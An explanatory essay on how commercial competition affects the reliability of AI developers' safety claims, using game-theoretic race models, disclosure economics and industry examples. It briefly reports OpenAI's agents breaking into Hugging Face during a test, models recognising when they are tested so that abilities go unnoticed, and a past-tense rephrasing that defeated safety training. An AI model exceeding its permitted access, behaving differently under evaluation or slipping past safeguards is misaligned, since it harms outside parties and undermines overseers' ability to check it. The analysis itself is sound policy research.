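# How commercial competition shapes the safety claims of AI developers

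## What a safety claim is and who relies on it

A safety claim is a public statement in which an AI developer says that a model, a safeguard or its own conduct keeps some risk acceptably low. For example, a developer might say that its model refuses to help with weapons, or that it reviews every release. Frontier developers usually publish such claims when they release a model. These are the companies that train the most capable, or nearly the most capable, general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of work, such as answering questions, writing software or searching the web. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google.

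The company that makes a safety claim normally also sells the product and runs most of the tests behind the claim. Drug companies test their own products too, but a regulator reads the results before anyone can buy the drug. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that no established mechanism yet exists for checking, before an AI model is released, its developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable.

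### Five kinds of claim

Some claims concern a product's behaviour. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to act, and in October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and harm minimisation. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that, according to the company, current models do not yet fully reflect the document. The Model Spec is therefore an aim. It would become a claim if OpenAI said that a particular model met it. Anyone with an account could then look for counterexamples, though only in the situations they thought to try.

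A claim that a dangerous capability is absent is much harder to check. Testers who fail to get a model to help with a pathogen may have asked badly. Trying to bring out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and without it a test understates what the model can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's abilities. Developers therefore often make a weaker claim. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models had reached a dangerous level of capability.

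Another kind of safety claim is that a safeguard works. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own over many steps) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a November post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes the barriers that now cut its training computers off from the internet and says it has its strongest models continually try to get out. Such testing can show only that the barriers hold against the attacks somebody has tried. Much simpler attacks have defeated safeguards. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who got past a model's safety training by rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense.

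Claims about a company's procedures are different because the evidence is internal to the company. OpenAI says a model needs a safety review before it can move to the next stage of development. In an overview of its practices, Anthropic (2025) lists three channels for employees to raise concerns, including an anonymous one for reporting violations of its safety policy. Outsiders can read these descriptions, but they cannot observe the review or see how a complaint was handled.

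Finally, a developer may make a claim about what it will do in future. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy models above a certain level of danger until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. Nobody can verify such a promise when the company makes it. It may go untested for years, and the company can usually change it.

### From test to decision

A hypothetical example shows how a safety claim is made. A developer gives its new model 200 questions about problems that arise when growing a dangerous virus in a laboratory. The model answers 58 per cent correctly, while practising virologists average 65 per cent. The company concludes that the model would not meaningfully help a beginner and releases it with the ordinary filters. On launch day, the company states on its website, "Our testing found no significant biological risk."

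That sentence rests on a test (the 200 questions), a result (58 per cent), an inference (no meaningful help to a beginner) and a decision (release with ordinary filters). Any of these can be flawed even if the others are sound. The questions may not resemble laboratory work. The score might have been 75 if the testers had given the model a search engine and several attempts. The inference is the weakest part because it compares the model with the wrong people. A beginner might have scored 20, and a model that scores 58 could help that beginner a great deal. Even if the inference were sound, no score can settle how much remaining risk is acceptable, so someone would still have to decide that, with a launch date already scheduled.

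Developers draw on many tests at once, which makes the inference stronger but harder to follow. OpenAI writes that its verdict on whether a model has crossed a threshold reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". This seems reasonable when every test has known flaws, but it means that a reader with all the scores could not work out the verdict from them.

### System cards, safety frameworks and capability thresholds

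A system card, which some companies call a model card, is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic says its cards include scores on standard benchmarks, known limitations, some information about training, and the results of safety evaluations and red teaming. Safety evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. In red teaming, people attack the model to find its faults. The developer writes the card and decides what goes in it, though outside testers may contribute findings.

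A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. It covers the whole company rather than one model. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, and find that most concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on cyberattacks and on models that act autonomously. Approval is internal. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* leaves the final decision to the company's leadership. A board committee led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, oversees the process. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* states that company leadership will brief this committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, so the committee gets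 at least some of its information from the people it oversees. Some of this may have changed, because Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version of the framework was coming. Nvidia, the chip maker, grades its models by risk. The head of a business unit approves the assessment at the second-highest grade, and a committee, which the company describes as independent, approves it at the highest.

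Frameworks are based on capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI uses two. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and must have sufficient safeguards before release. One with Critical capability could open new routes, and needs safeguards while still in development. The wording of a threshold can determine whether a model crosses it. For biological and chemical weapons, one tier in the *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that give a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. A model can cross that threshold even if it adds little to what other models offer in 2026. Some companies instead measure the risk that a new model adds to what is already on the market, and the same model might stay below a threshold defined that way.

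Developers sometimes announce that a model has reached a threshold for dangerous capabilities. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI declared its model Astra the first to reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. A model at this threshold can, with the right tools, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI both defined the threshold and judged that Astra had met it.

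### Where the practice came from

These documents began as something more modest. In 2019 Mitchell, Wu, Zaldivar and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that every trained model should come with a short sheet listing its intended uses and its accuracy for different groups of people. They were worried about a face classifier failing on darker skin, not about weapons. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, gave the White House voluntary commitments to test their models before release, partly with outside experts, and to report publicly on capabilities and limitations. Anthropic dates the first version of its framework to that September, and the entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, dates OpenAI's to 18 December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers from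 several countries signed commitments to publish such frameworks. In five years developers had gone from describing their products to making promises about their own conduct, which are much harder to check.

### Who listens

Consumers are the largest audience for safety claims. OpenAI has told investors that about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or about 8.5 per cent of its weekly users, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, citing CNBC. Consumers want to hear that the product will not harm them or their children, and presumably that it will not refuse ordinary requests out of caution.

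A business customer has to answer to its own clients and lawyers, so it looks for reliability, confidentiality and documentation. Anthropic cites an accredited certification of its management system, which a purchasing department can keep on file. Investors want assurance that no disaster or lawsuit will interrupt sales, but they also need to know the risks. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reported that the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale warned that AI might behave unpredictably and advance faster than oversight.

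Governments want early notice of abilities that bear on national security, and some assurance that voluntary promises make legislation less urgent. OpenAI (2025) addressed governments directly in an update on its voluntary commitments for the AI summit in Paris. Staff are a smaller but well-informed audience, since they can compare the public statement with what they see at work. They can also leave, and according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*, Anthropic began with people who left OpenAI because they worried about safety.

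### Why buyers cannot judge safety for themselves

In 1973 the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni coined the term "credence goods" for products whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using them. Car repairs are the usual example. The car runs, but the owner never learns whether it needed the new part.

Much of AI safety fits this description. A programmer can tell within an hour whether a model writes good code, but never finds out whether it would have helped a stranger build a weapon. A year without a disaster could be the result of good safeguards or of luck. Some faults do show up in use, such as an invented fact that the reader knows is wrong, but appearances can mislead even in everyday use. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained models to sound warm, a trait that users would notice and probably like. These models became 10 to 30 percentage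 points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores hardly differed from those of the more reliable versions.

Developers know much more about their models than buyers do, including what data they used, what problems came up in training and how the model did in internal tests. They keep much of this private, partly for legitimate reasons such as protecting trade secrets and security. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the work, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Buyers therefore have to rely on what the developer tells them, or on the findings of someone the developer has given access.

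### Harm to people outside the sale

Better information would not be enough, because many of the people an AI system can hurt are neither its maker nor its customers. Economists call this a market failure because the product's price leaves out part of its cost to society. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a user generating sexual imagery of a real person without that person's consent.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safeguard costs $10 million and prevents an expected $100 million of harm, of which only $4 million would fall on the developer and its customers. Society would gain $90 million, but the developer and its customers would lose $6 million, however well they understood the risk. The developer therefore has less reason to make its product safe, but it still has reason to say the product is safe, since saying so costs little.

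Lawsuits and lost reputation make the company bear some of the harm. How much is unclear, because such harms are hard to trace to a particular design choice and the courts have not settled who is liable. The break-in at Hugging Face harmed an outside company, but it also led to more computing work for OpenAI. Constantin put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. A rival that skipped such monitoring could use that capacity for training or for customers.

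### The size and pace of the market

Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 47 per cent more than in the second quarter and up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*. It listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November. Its outstanding shares were worth about $1.27 trillion at the close that day, or $1.75 trillion including stock options and similar rights, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026).

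The figures for OpenAI, still a private company, are less certain. Interfax-Ukraine reports third-quarter revenue of about $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Investors reportedly valued the company at $1.25 trillion in November, but The Rio Times' *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* (2026) found no confirmation from OpenAI. The company's last confirmed valuation was $852 billion in March.

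How quickly products age probably matters more for safety claims than these totals. Grandhi (2026), in *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test*, reports that models less than six months old brought in over 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the September quarter, and that many of its customers have no long-term contract and can cut their use as competing models improve. Those models earned about $1 billion a week. A week of extra testing would cost far less than that, since customers would mostly keep using the previous model, but a delay of several months could cost that much. OpenAI said in November that its new safety requirements slow its releases and that it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its standards.

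## The view that competition weakens safety claims

A developer that tests for longer gives its rivals more time to sell without competition from it. On one view, this pressure makes safety claims less reliable across the industry, even if every company would rather be careful. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), then researchers at OpenAI, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that competition leads each company to spend less on safety than it would if it had the market to itself. To see how bad things could get, they assumed that AI companies care only about profit, though they did not believe this.

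Some AI executives describe their position in similar terms. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Such statements are weak evidence by themselves, because executives who blame rivals for their company's pace are also excusing it.

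Specialists share this worry. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks. Competitive dynamics, meaning a race that makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems, tied for the highest severity. The experts estimated a 16.6 per cent chance that it would cause a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They lowered their estimate to between 5 and 10 per cent if governments and companies adopt practical safeguards.

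### Two developers and a launch date

Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers A and B are about to launch competing models in a market worth $10 billion. Each can test fully or cut its testing short. If they launch together, they earn $5 billion each. If only one cuts its testing short, it launches first and earns $8 billion, leaving $2 billion for the other. Each company that cuts its testing short also costs each developer an expected $1 billion, because an accident with either model would frighten both developers' customers.

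| Profits in $ billion | B tests fully | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | A 5, B 5 | A 1, B 7 |
| **A cuts testing** | A 7, B 1 | A 3, B 3 |

If B tests fully, A earns 7 by cutting and 5 by testing. If B cuts, A earns 3 by cutting and 1 by testing. A therefore earns more by cutting, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both cut and earn 3, although each would have earned 5 if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither company is reckless or wrong about the danger, so better information about the risk would not change what they do.

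### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

The table allows only two choices, but *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first transformative AI in which each team chooses how much safety to give up. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and then picks a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so every precaution lowers a team's score. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference because their AIs are never used.

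A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team does not mind who wins when e is 0, but losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster when e is 1. The parameter μ sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is large, differences in skill usually decide the race, and a team gains little by cutting safety.

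Armstrong and his co-authors then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. In one case there are two teams, e is 1, μ is 2, and neither team knows any team's capability, including its own. Each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. A team could raise that chance to about 55 per cent by lowering its safety from 1 to 0.9, but its AI would work only 90 per cent of the time, so its chance of winning with a working AI would fall to just under 50 per cent. Both teams therefore keep full safety, and the risk of disaster is zero.

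If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, then in equilibrium each sets its safety at half its capability, so a team with a capability of 1 takes a 50 per cent risk. Weaker teams take bigger risks because they would probably lose otherwise. The stronger, safer team still wins, which limits the damage, but the overall risk of disaster rises to 33 per cent.

If both teams know both capabilities, the risk of disaster is 42 per cent. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead and chooses a safety level of 0.8. The second team can overtake it by going just below 0.5, and it prefers a nearly even chance of success to losing, which is worth nothing to it. The leader has to lower its own safety level to stay in front. The undercutting ends only when the leader reaches 0.3, because the second team would then have to give up every precaution to overtake. The leader wins, with a 70 per cent chance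 of disaster. A team that knows the exact gap can work out which cut in safety would win, while a team that knows nothing about its rival can only guess whether a small cut would change the result.

The formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster for other races with μ at 2:

| Race | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
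| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More rivals and more enmity between them generally make races to develop AI more dangerous. But if skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams reduce the danger, because a team weak enough to be reckless is less likely to win.

The finding about information depends on each team making a single choice, which limits its use as an argument against publishing test results. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms develop a dangerous technology until they decide to stop, and each can respond to the other. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither continues beyond a certain point, because each knows that if it stops, its rival will too. If the news travels slowly enough, both may continue until disaster. Fudenberg and Koh find that this can also happen when firms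 have little trust that their rivals are rational. A system card may contain news of a firm's progress, which can speed up a race, as well as news of its restraint, which can end one.

### When companies would cooperate

Askell and colleagues set out when a company would do better to be careful. Let p be the probability, in the company's estimation, that its rival will test fully. Testing fully pays if

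p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

where a is its profit if both test, b if it alone tests, c if it alone cuts, and d if both cut. (The letter c no longer means capability.) With the numbers from the payoff table, the left side is 1 + 4p and the right side is 3 + 4p. Cutting is worth $2 billion more however much the company trusts its rival.

Companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other more (a higher p), gain more from being careful together (a higher a), lose less by being careful when a rival cheats (a higher b), gain less by cheating (a lower c), or suffer more when they all cheat (a lower d). Suppose customers would pay a company $3 billion less if it alone had cut its testing. Then c falls from 7 to 4, and full testing is more profitable whenever p is above two-thirds. This is what game theorists call a stag hunt. It is now stable for both companies to test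 fully and also for both to cut testing, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. But customers can impose this penalty only if they can tell which company cut its testing, and they usually can't, because safety is usually a credence good.

Drug companies also profit from being first, but Askell and colleagues argue that regulation, liability and customers hold them to a higher minimum standard of safety. They expected all three pressures to be weaker for AI, partly because developers themselves may not know how risky a system is. Industries can also regulate themselves. American nuclear plant operators have an organisation that inspects their plants, and observers generally rate it above a comparable programme in the chemical industry. One possible reason is that a government regulator monitors the nuclear programme and can impose penalties.

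A post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, argues that the danger of building AI can give a developer reason to hold back as long as its rivals do. Suppose a developer that builds alone gains W if all goes well and loses D in a disaster, which has probability q. If its rival holds back, it should hold back too whenever q × D is greater than (1 − q) × W. If D is nine times W, a q of just over 10 per cent is enough. The argument works for disasters that would ruin the builder along with everyone else. It applies much less to the ordinary failures that rushed testing misses, because most of that harm falls on other people.

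Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also reject the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people across most mental work. They think that racing gains less than its supporters expect and provokes rivals to race. They still assume that a developer in a race gives up some safety for speed, and the argument about safety claims requires only that assumption.

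### How people behave in a laboratory race

These models assume that companies calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested what people actually do by having pairs of online volunteers play competing companies. The set-up resembles a model in *To regulate or not* (2019), in which safe developers spend more and move more slowly.

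In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and earned 1.4 units more than Safe whatever the rival did. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 per cent chance of ending the game. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units. A winner who had played Unsafe in every round then had a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance, depending on the group, of losing everything earned in the race. The risk was proportionally lower for winners who had played Unsafe less often. In the 60 per cent group, for example, a winner who had played it in half the rounds faced a 30 per cent risk.

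The results supported neither of the two main predictions the researchers had registered in advance. People in the 90 per cent group did not play measurably safer than those in the 60 per cent group, and a separate test of each person's appetite for risk did not predict how they played.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in the choices of 338 players and found, most clearly, that people copied their rivals. For a player who was level in the race and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were almost twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In one version of the analysis, when both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. The effect was not statistically significant in another version, and it disappeared or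 reversed among players who had just chosen Unsafe.

The researchers found these patterns after their predictions had failed, so the patterns need a new test. The experiment also could not show that competition makes people less careful, because every player had a rival and there was no comparison group of people developing alone. Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier experiments with contests in which people took more risks when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took most of the prize, though the effect depended on the details. The laboratory evidence supports the idea that carelessness spreads from one competitor to another, but it gives little indication of how much carelessness a real market would produce.

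### From less safety to weaker claims

The teams in these models choose their precautions but make no safety claims, so the view needs a further argument to connect less safety work with less reliable claims. One such argument is that safety work includes finding out how safe a product is. Askell and colleagues define responsible development as requiring both a tolerable risk and enough evidence for the estimate of that risk. A company in a hurry can gather less of that evidence, which would make its safety claims less reliable.

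Suppose testers send a model 3,000 harmful requests, chosen at random from the kind that concerns them, and it refuses them all. They can be 95 per cent confident that it would comply with fewer than about one in 1,000 such requests. If they have time for only 300 and the model refuses all of those, they can be equally confident only that it would comply with fewer than about one in 100. The company can truthfully report in both cases that its testing found no failures.

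A company that saves time by cutting back on elicitation usually also gets a more reassuring score for a dangerous ability. Good evidence also takes more work than it used to. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often recognise when they are being tested, and that dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release.

Competition can also discourage a company from looking for bad results or publishing them. If a company reports that its model gave dangerous advice in 2 per cent of tests, a rival's sales staff can quote the figure, even if the rival never ran the test. An injured user's lawyer can also quote it to show that the company knew. A company that doesn't run the test has no figure to disclose. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes the related argument that the race to build AI far more capable than people encourages secrecy and so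 makes the risks harder to debate in public. In a contrary theory, buyers treat silence as bad news, which forces companies to disclose.

The details that would let an outsider check a claim can also be useful to competitors. Suppose testers doubled a model's score on a difficult task by giving it software tools and 20 attempts. Readers need to know this to interpret the score, but a rival could use the same method to improve its own product. Similarly, an exact description of a filter could help rivals copy it and attackers evade it. The company may therefore publish the score without the method, leaving readers unable to tell whether the test was thorough. They also cannot tell whether the company withheld the details to protect the public or to keep its lead over competitors.

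A company can do all of this without lying. Its claim may keep the same wording from one AI model to the next while the evidence behind it shrinks. However, this part of the view is inferred from incentives, and none of the models or experiments above measured what companies publish.

### How realistic are the assumptions?

Armstrong and his co-authors assume a race with one winner, but the AI market has no obvious end point, and late entrants can learn from a leader's research and mistakes. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that the first company may have no lasting advantage, which would make speed less valuable. But they argue that companies may instead race indefinitely to stay ahead, which still rewards speed when the leaders are close together. Anthropic's sales fit this pattern, since most of its revenue comes from models less than six months old. A race without an end also gives companies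 time to build trust and to retaliate against a rival that cheats, so cooperation should be easier than in a single round.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a follow-up to *Racing to Ruin*, models a race with no finish line. Two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a fixed, slower pace. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of that research. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, the leader waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can persist. The firms care only about their own profits, so a danger that is low for them could still be serious for everyone else. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

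In the models, safety work also always slows development. Some safety work pays for itself, since an AI system that invents facts less often is both safer and easier to sell. Testing whether a system gives help with pathogens has no such benefit for most customers, so the trade-off between safety and speed remains for the dangers that buyers cannot judge.

Competition can draw money, as well as time, away from safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed. When there are few firms, giving each of them more resources can reduce the risk of catastrophe, because they spend some of the extra on safety. Above a certain number of firms, more resources make the race more dangerous. Firms then keep racing even though each expects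 reaching AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. But in the same model, a company that can convincingly commit to going slowly gives its rivals reason to slow down too.

Neither the payoff table nor the 2013 model includes liability for harm to outsiders, and adding it can reverse the result. If each company that cut its testing had to pay an expected $3 billion in damages, A would earn 4 by cutting and 5 by testing when B tests, and 0 by cutting and 1 by testing when B cuts. Both companies would then test fully, whether or not they trusted each other. Courts may not be able to impose such damages, because harms from AI are often hard to trace. Askell and colleagues add that a company cannot pay more than it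 has, so it may give too little weight to the worst accidents. Liability could also give a company more reason to prevent harm but more reason to keep a damaging test result out of its system card.

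## The view that competition can reward honest claims

On a more hopeful view, competition can make safety claims more honest. If a company hides a bad test result, any rival with a better result can advertise it. Developers copy one another's good practices because none of them wants to look careless. Those with strong evidence publish it, which casts suspicion on those that publish nothing. Rivals also have the skill to test each other's products and a reason to expose false claims.

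Customers can punish a false claim only if someone discovers it. Suppose a lie would bring a developer $50 million this year, and exposure would cost it $1 billion in later sales. Lying then pays only if the chance of exposure is below 5 per cent. Competition raises the cost of exposure because customers who feel deceived can switch to another product. But if outsiders cannot check a claim, the chance of exposure may be far below 5 per cent.

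### The race to the top

Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, call the copying of good practices a "race to the top". Anthropic (2026) says such a race gives companies reason to strengthen their safeguards rather than weaken them. The company published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, partly to encourage others to write similar ones. It hoped these would become a voluntary industry standard or help shape laws.

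In a 2024 interview, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei described how one company's safety work can put pressure on its competitors. One of Anthropic's early teams worked on interpretability, research that looks inside a model to find out why it behaves as it does. The work had no commercial use for years, but it attracted recruits. Amodei would ask them to tell the companies they had turned down why they chose Anthropic, and those companies then started interpretability teams too. He thought that some of them admired the research and others worried about appearances: "No one wants to look like the irresponsible actor." Anthropic then no longer had an advantage and needed a new practice that others lacked.

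The argument holds only if Anthropic is a serious competitor, because rivals can ignore a company that takes neither staff nor customers from them. It therefore also justifies Anthropic's commercial ambitions, which is a reason to examine it carefully. In the personal blog post *Two Anthropics*, Dubach argues that rivals have less incentive to copy Anthropic once it competes with them for revenue and contracts. The opposite seems at least as likely, because a company that is losing customers has more reason to copy whatever is attracting them to a rival.

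Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published for the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic has also promised to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard works better and if the cost is comparable. A rival that believes this promise loses less by adopting a better safeguard first, because it can expect Anthropic to bear a similar cost soon. But the promise doesn't cover safeguards that would cost Anthropic much more, and companies probably need the most encouragement to adopt expensive ones.

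### Imitation or regulation?

Safety frameworks are the clearest case of a practice that spread. Anthropic published the first, and OpenAI followed three months later. Anthropic says Google DeepMind also adopted one within a few months, but Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that followed and say many modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's policy. *We read every lab’s safety plan so you don’t have to*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds a similar basic structure in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

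Anthropic says that some other companies have also built classifiers that screen requests and answers for help with biological weapons. In a public interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said that other companies had often followed Anthropic's lead and that Anthropic had sometimes followed theirs. Much of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which also claims the credit. Anthropic's influence on interpretability research is also less clear than Amodei suggested. Chris Olah, the co-founder who led that work at Anthropic, had done similar research at Google and OpenAI, so neither company needed Anthropic to introduce it to the idea.

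Dubach suggests that the frameworks may look alike because large developers faced similar regulatory pressure. No law required a framework in 2023, so legal duties cannot explain why OpenAI wrote one, but governments were already pressing companies. The White House commitments came before Anthropic's policy, and the later Seoul commitments included more developers. Imitation probably explains much of the early resemblance, while government pressure better explains why so many companies adopted frameworks.

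The two causes have also reinforced each other. California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish frameworks, and Anthropic and GovAI's researchers say that the earlier voluntary frameworks influenced those rules. A practice that one company starts can therefore become a legal requirement for companies that would not otherwise have adopted it.

Companies can copy a competitor's weaker safety commitments as easily as its stronger ones. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, and Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use that decision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

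*Don't rely on a race to the top*, a post on LessWrong, accepts that customers' complaints push companies to fix unreliable models. It argues that this still leaves an "adoption problem", the problem of getting every relevant developer to adopt safe enough practices. If four of five developers block requests for help with a pathogen, an attacker can use the fifth developer's model, even if competition has greatly improved the average safeguard.

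Amodei does not claim that competition is enough, and Fortune (2025) reports that he also supports regulation. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei’s new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic proposed in 2026 requiring the most capable developers to produce safety frameworks, system cards for high-risk models and regular risk reports.

### Why silence can look like bad news

Economists have a separate argument for expecting honest disclosure, known as unravelling, which does not require companies to imitate each other. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) showed that sellers who can prove their quality at no cost will reveal it, even when it is low. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reached a similar result, in which buyers assume that any information a salesman withholds is unfavourable.

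Grossman gives the example of a seller with a closed box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller is not allowed to lie but can be vague. If he says the box contains at least six apples, a buyer can conclude that it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, the buyer can conclude that the box is empty.

The same reasoning applies to five developers that have all run the same safety test, with true scores of 1 (the worst), 2, 3, 4 and 5. Suppose buyers will pay $1 million for each point. They know the five scores but not which developer has which, so they pay a developer that hasn't disclosed its score the average value of all the undisclosed scores.

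| Round | Scores of silent developers | Price paid to a silent developer | Scores published next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | $3 million | 4 and 5 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | $2 million | 3 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | $1.5 million | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | $1 million | None |

In the first round, the two best developers can earn $4 million and $5 million by publishing, instead of $3 million by staying silent. The middle developer would earn $3 million either way, so it waits. Once the best two have published, staying silent would earn it only $2 million, so it publishes too. In the end only the worst developer is silent, and buyers know from its silence that it is the worst. Buyers who can work this out in advance don't need to wait for the rounds.

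Grossman thought the result was reasonably obvious for competing sellers, and he wrote his proof for a monopolist. Disclosure in his model therefore depends more on sceptical buyers than on rivalry. Competitors still make scepticism easier, because a buyer who sees published scores from four developers will notice that a fifth has published none.

Whole industries oppose disclosure rules, although only the worst companies would have reason to do so if unravelling worked this well in practice. In 1998, for example, the US National Restaurant Association fought a requirement for restaurants in Los Angeles County to display their hygiene grades.

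### Why unravelling stops

One explanation is that disclosure is costly, as Robert Verrecchia argued in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). Suppose each of the five developers loses $1.2 million by publishing its score, perhaps because rivals learn from its methods. The best developer would still publish, since it would keep $3.8 million, compared with $3 million if it stayed silent. Silent developers would then receive $2.5 million each, so the developer with a score of 4 would also publish and keep $2.8 million. The remaining three would then receive $2 million each for staying silent. The developer with a score of 3 would keep only $1.8 million by publishing, so it would stay silent, as would the two below it.

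Publishing safety information carries risks for AI developers, because rivals, attackers and injured users' lawyers can all use it. Even an honest company therefore has a plausible reason to say little, so buyers cannot safely treat its silence as proof of a bad result.

Unravelling can also stop because some sellers have no evidence to disclose, a case Ronald Dye analysed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Suppose publishing is free again and five of ten developers have not run the test. Their average quality is 3. The other five scored 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If the developers that scored 1 and 2 stay silent, the seven silent developers have an average quality of about 2.6. The two with low scores are better off being judged by that average than publishing their results.

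This fits AI well when a danger is new and few good tests for it exist. It fits less well when a developer's safety framework commits it to a particular test, because buyers then know to expect a result. Even so, a developer that runs ten tests and publishes eight does not appear to be withholding results, and readers may never learn about the other two.

The freedom to hide bad results can encourage companies to run tests. One of the five untested developers could run the test privately and publish only a score of 3 or more. If every score is equally likely, it would earn about $3.4 million on average, compared with $2.6 million if it never tested. If a law made companies publish every result but did not make them run the test, buyers would learn from a developer's silence only that it had not tested. They would pay it $3 million, the same as the average for developers that had tested, so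 testing would no longer increase what a developer could expect to earn.

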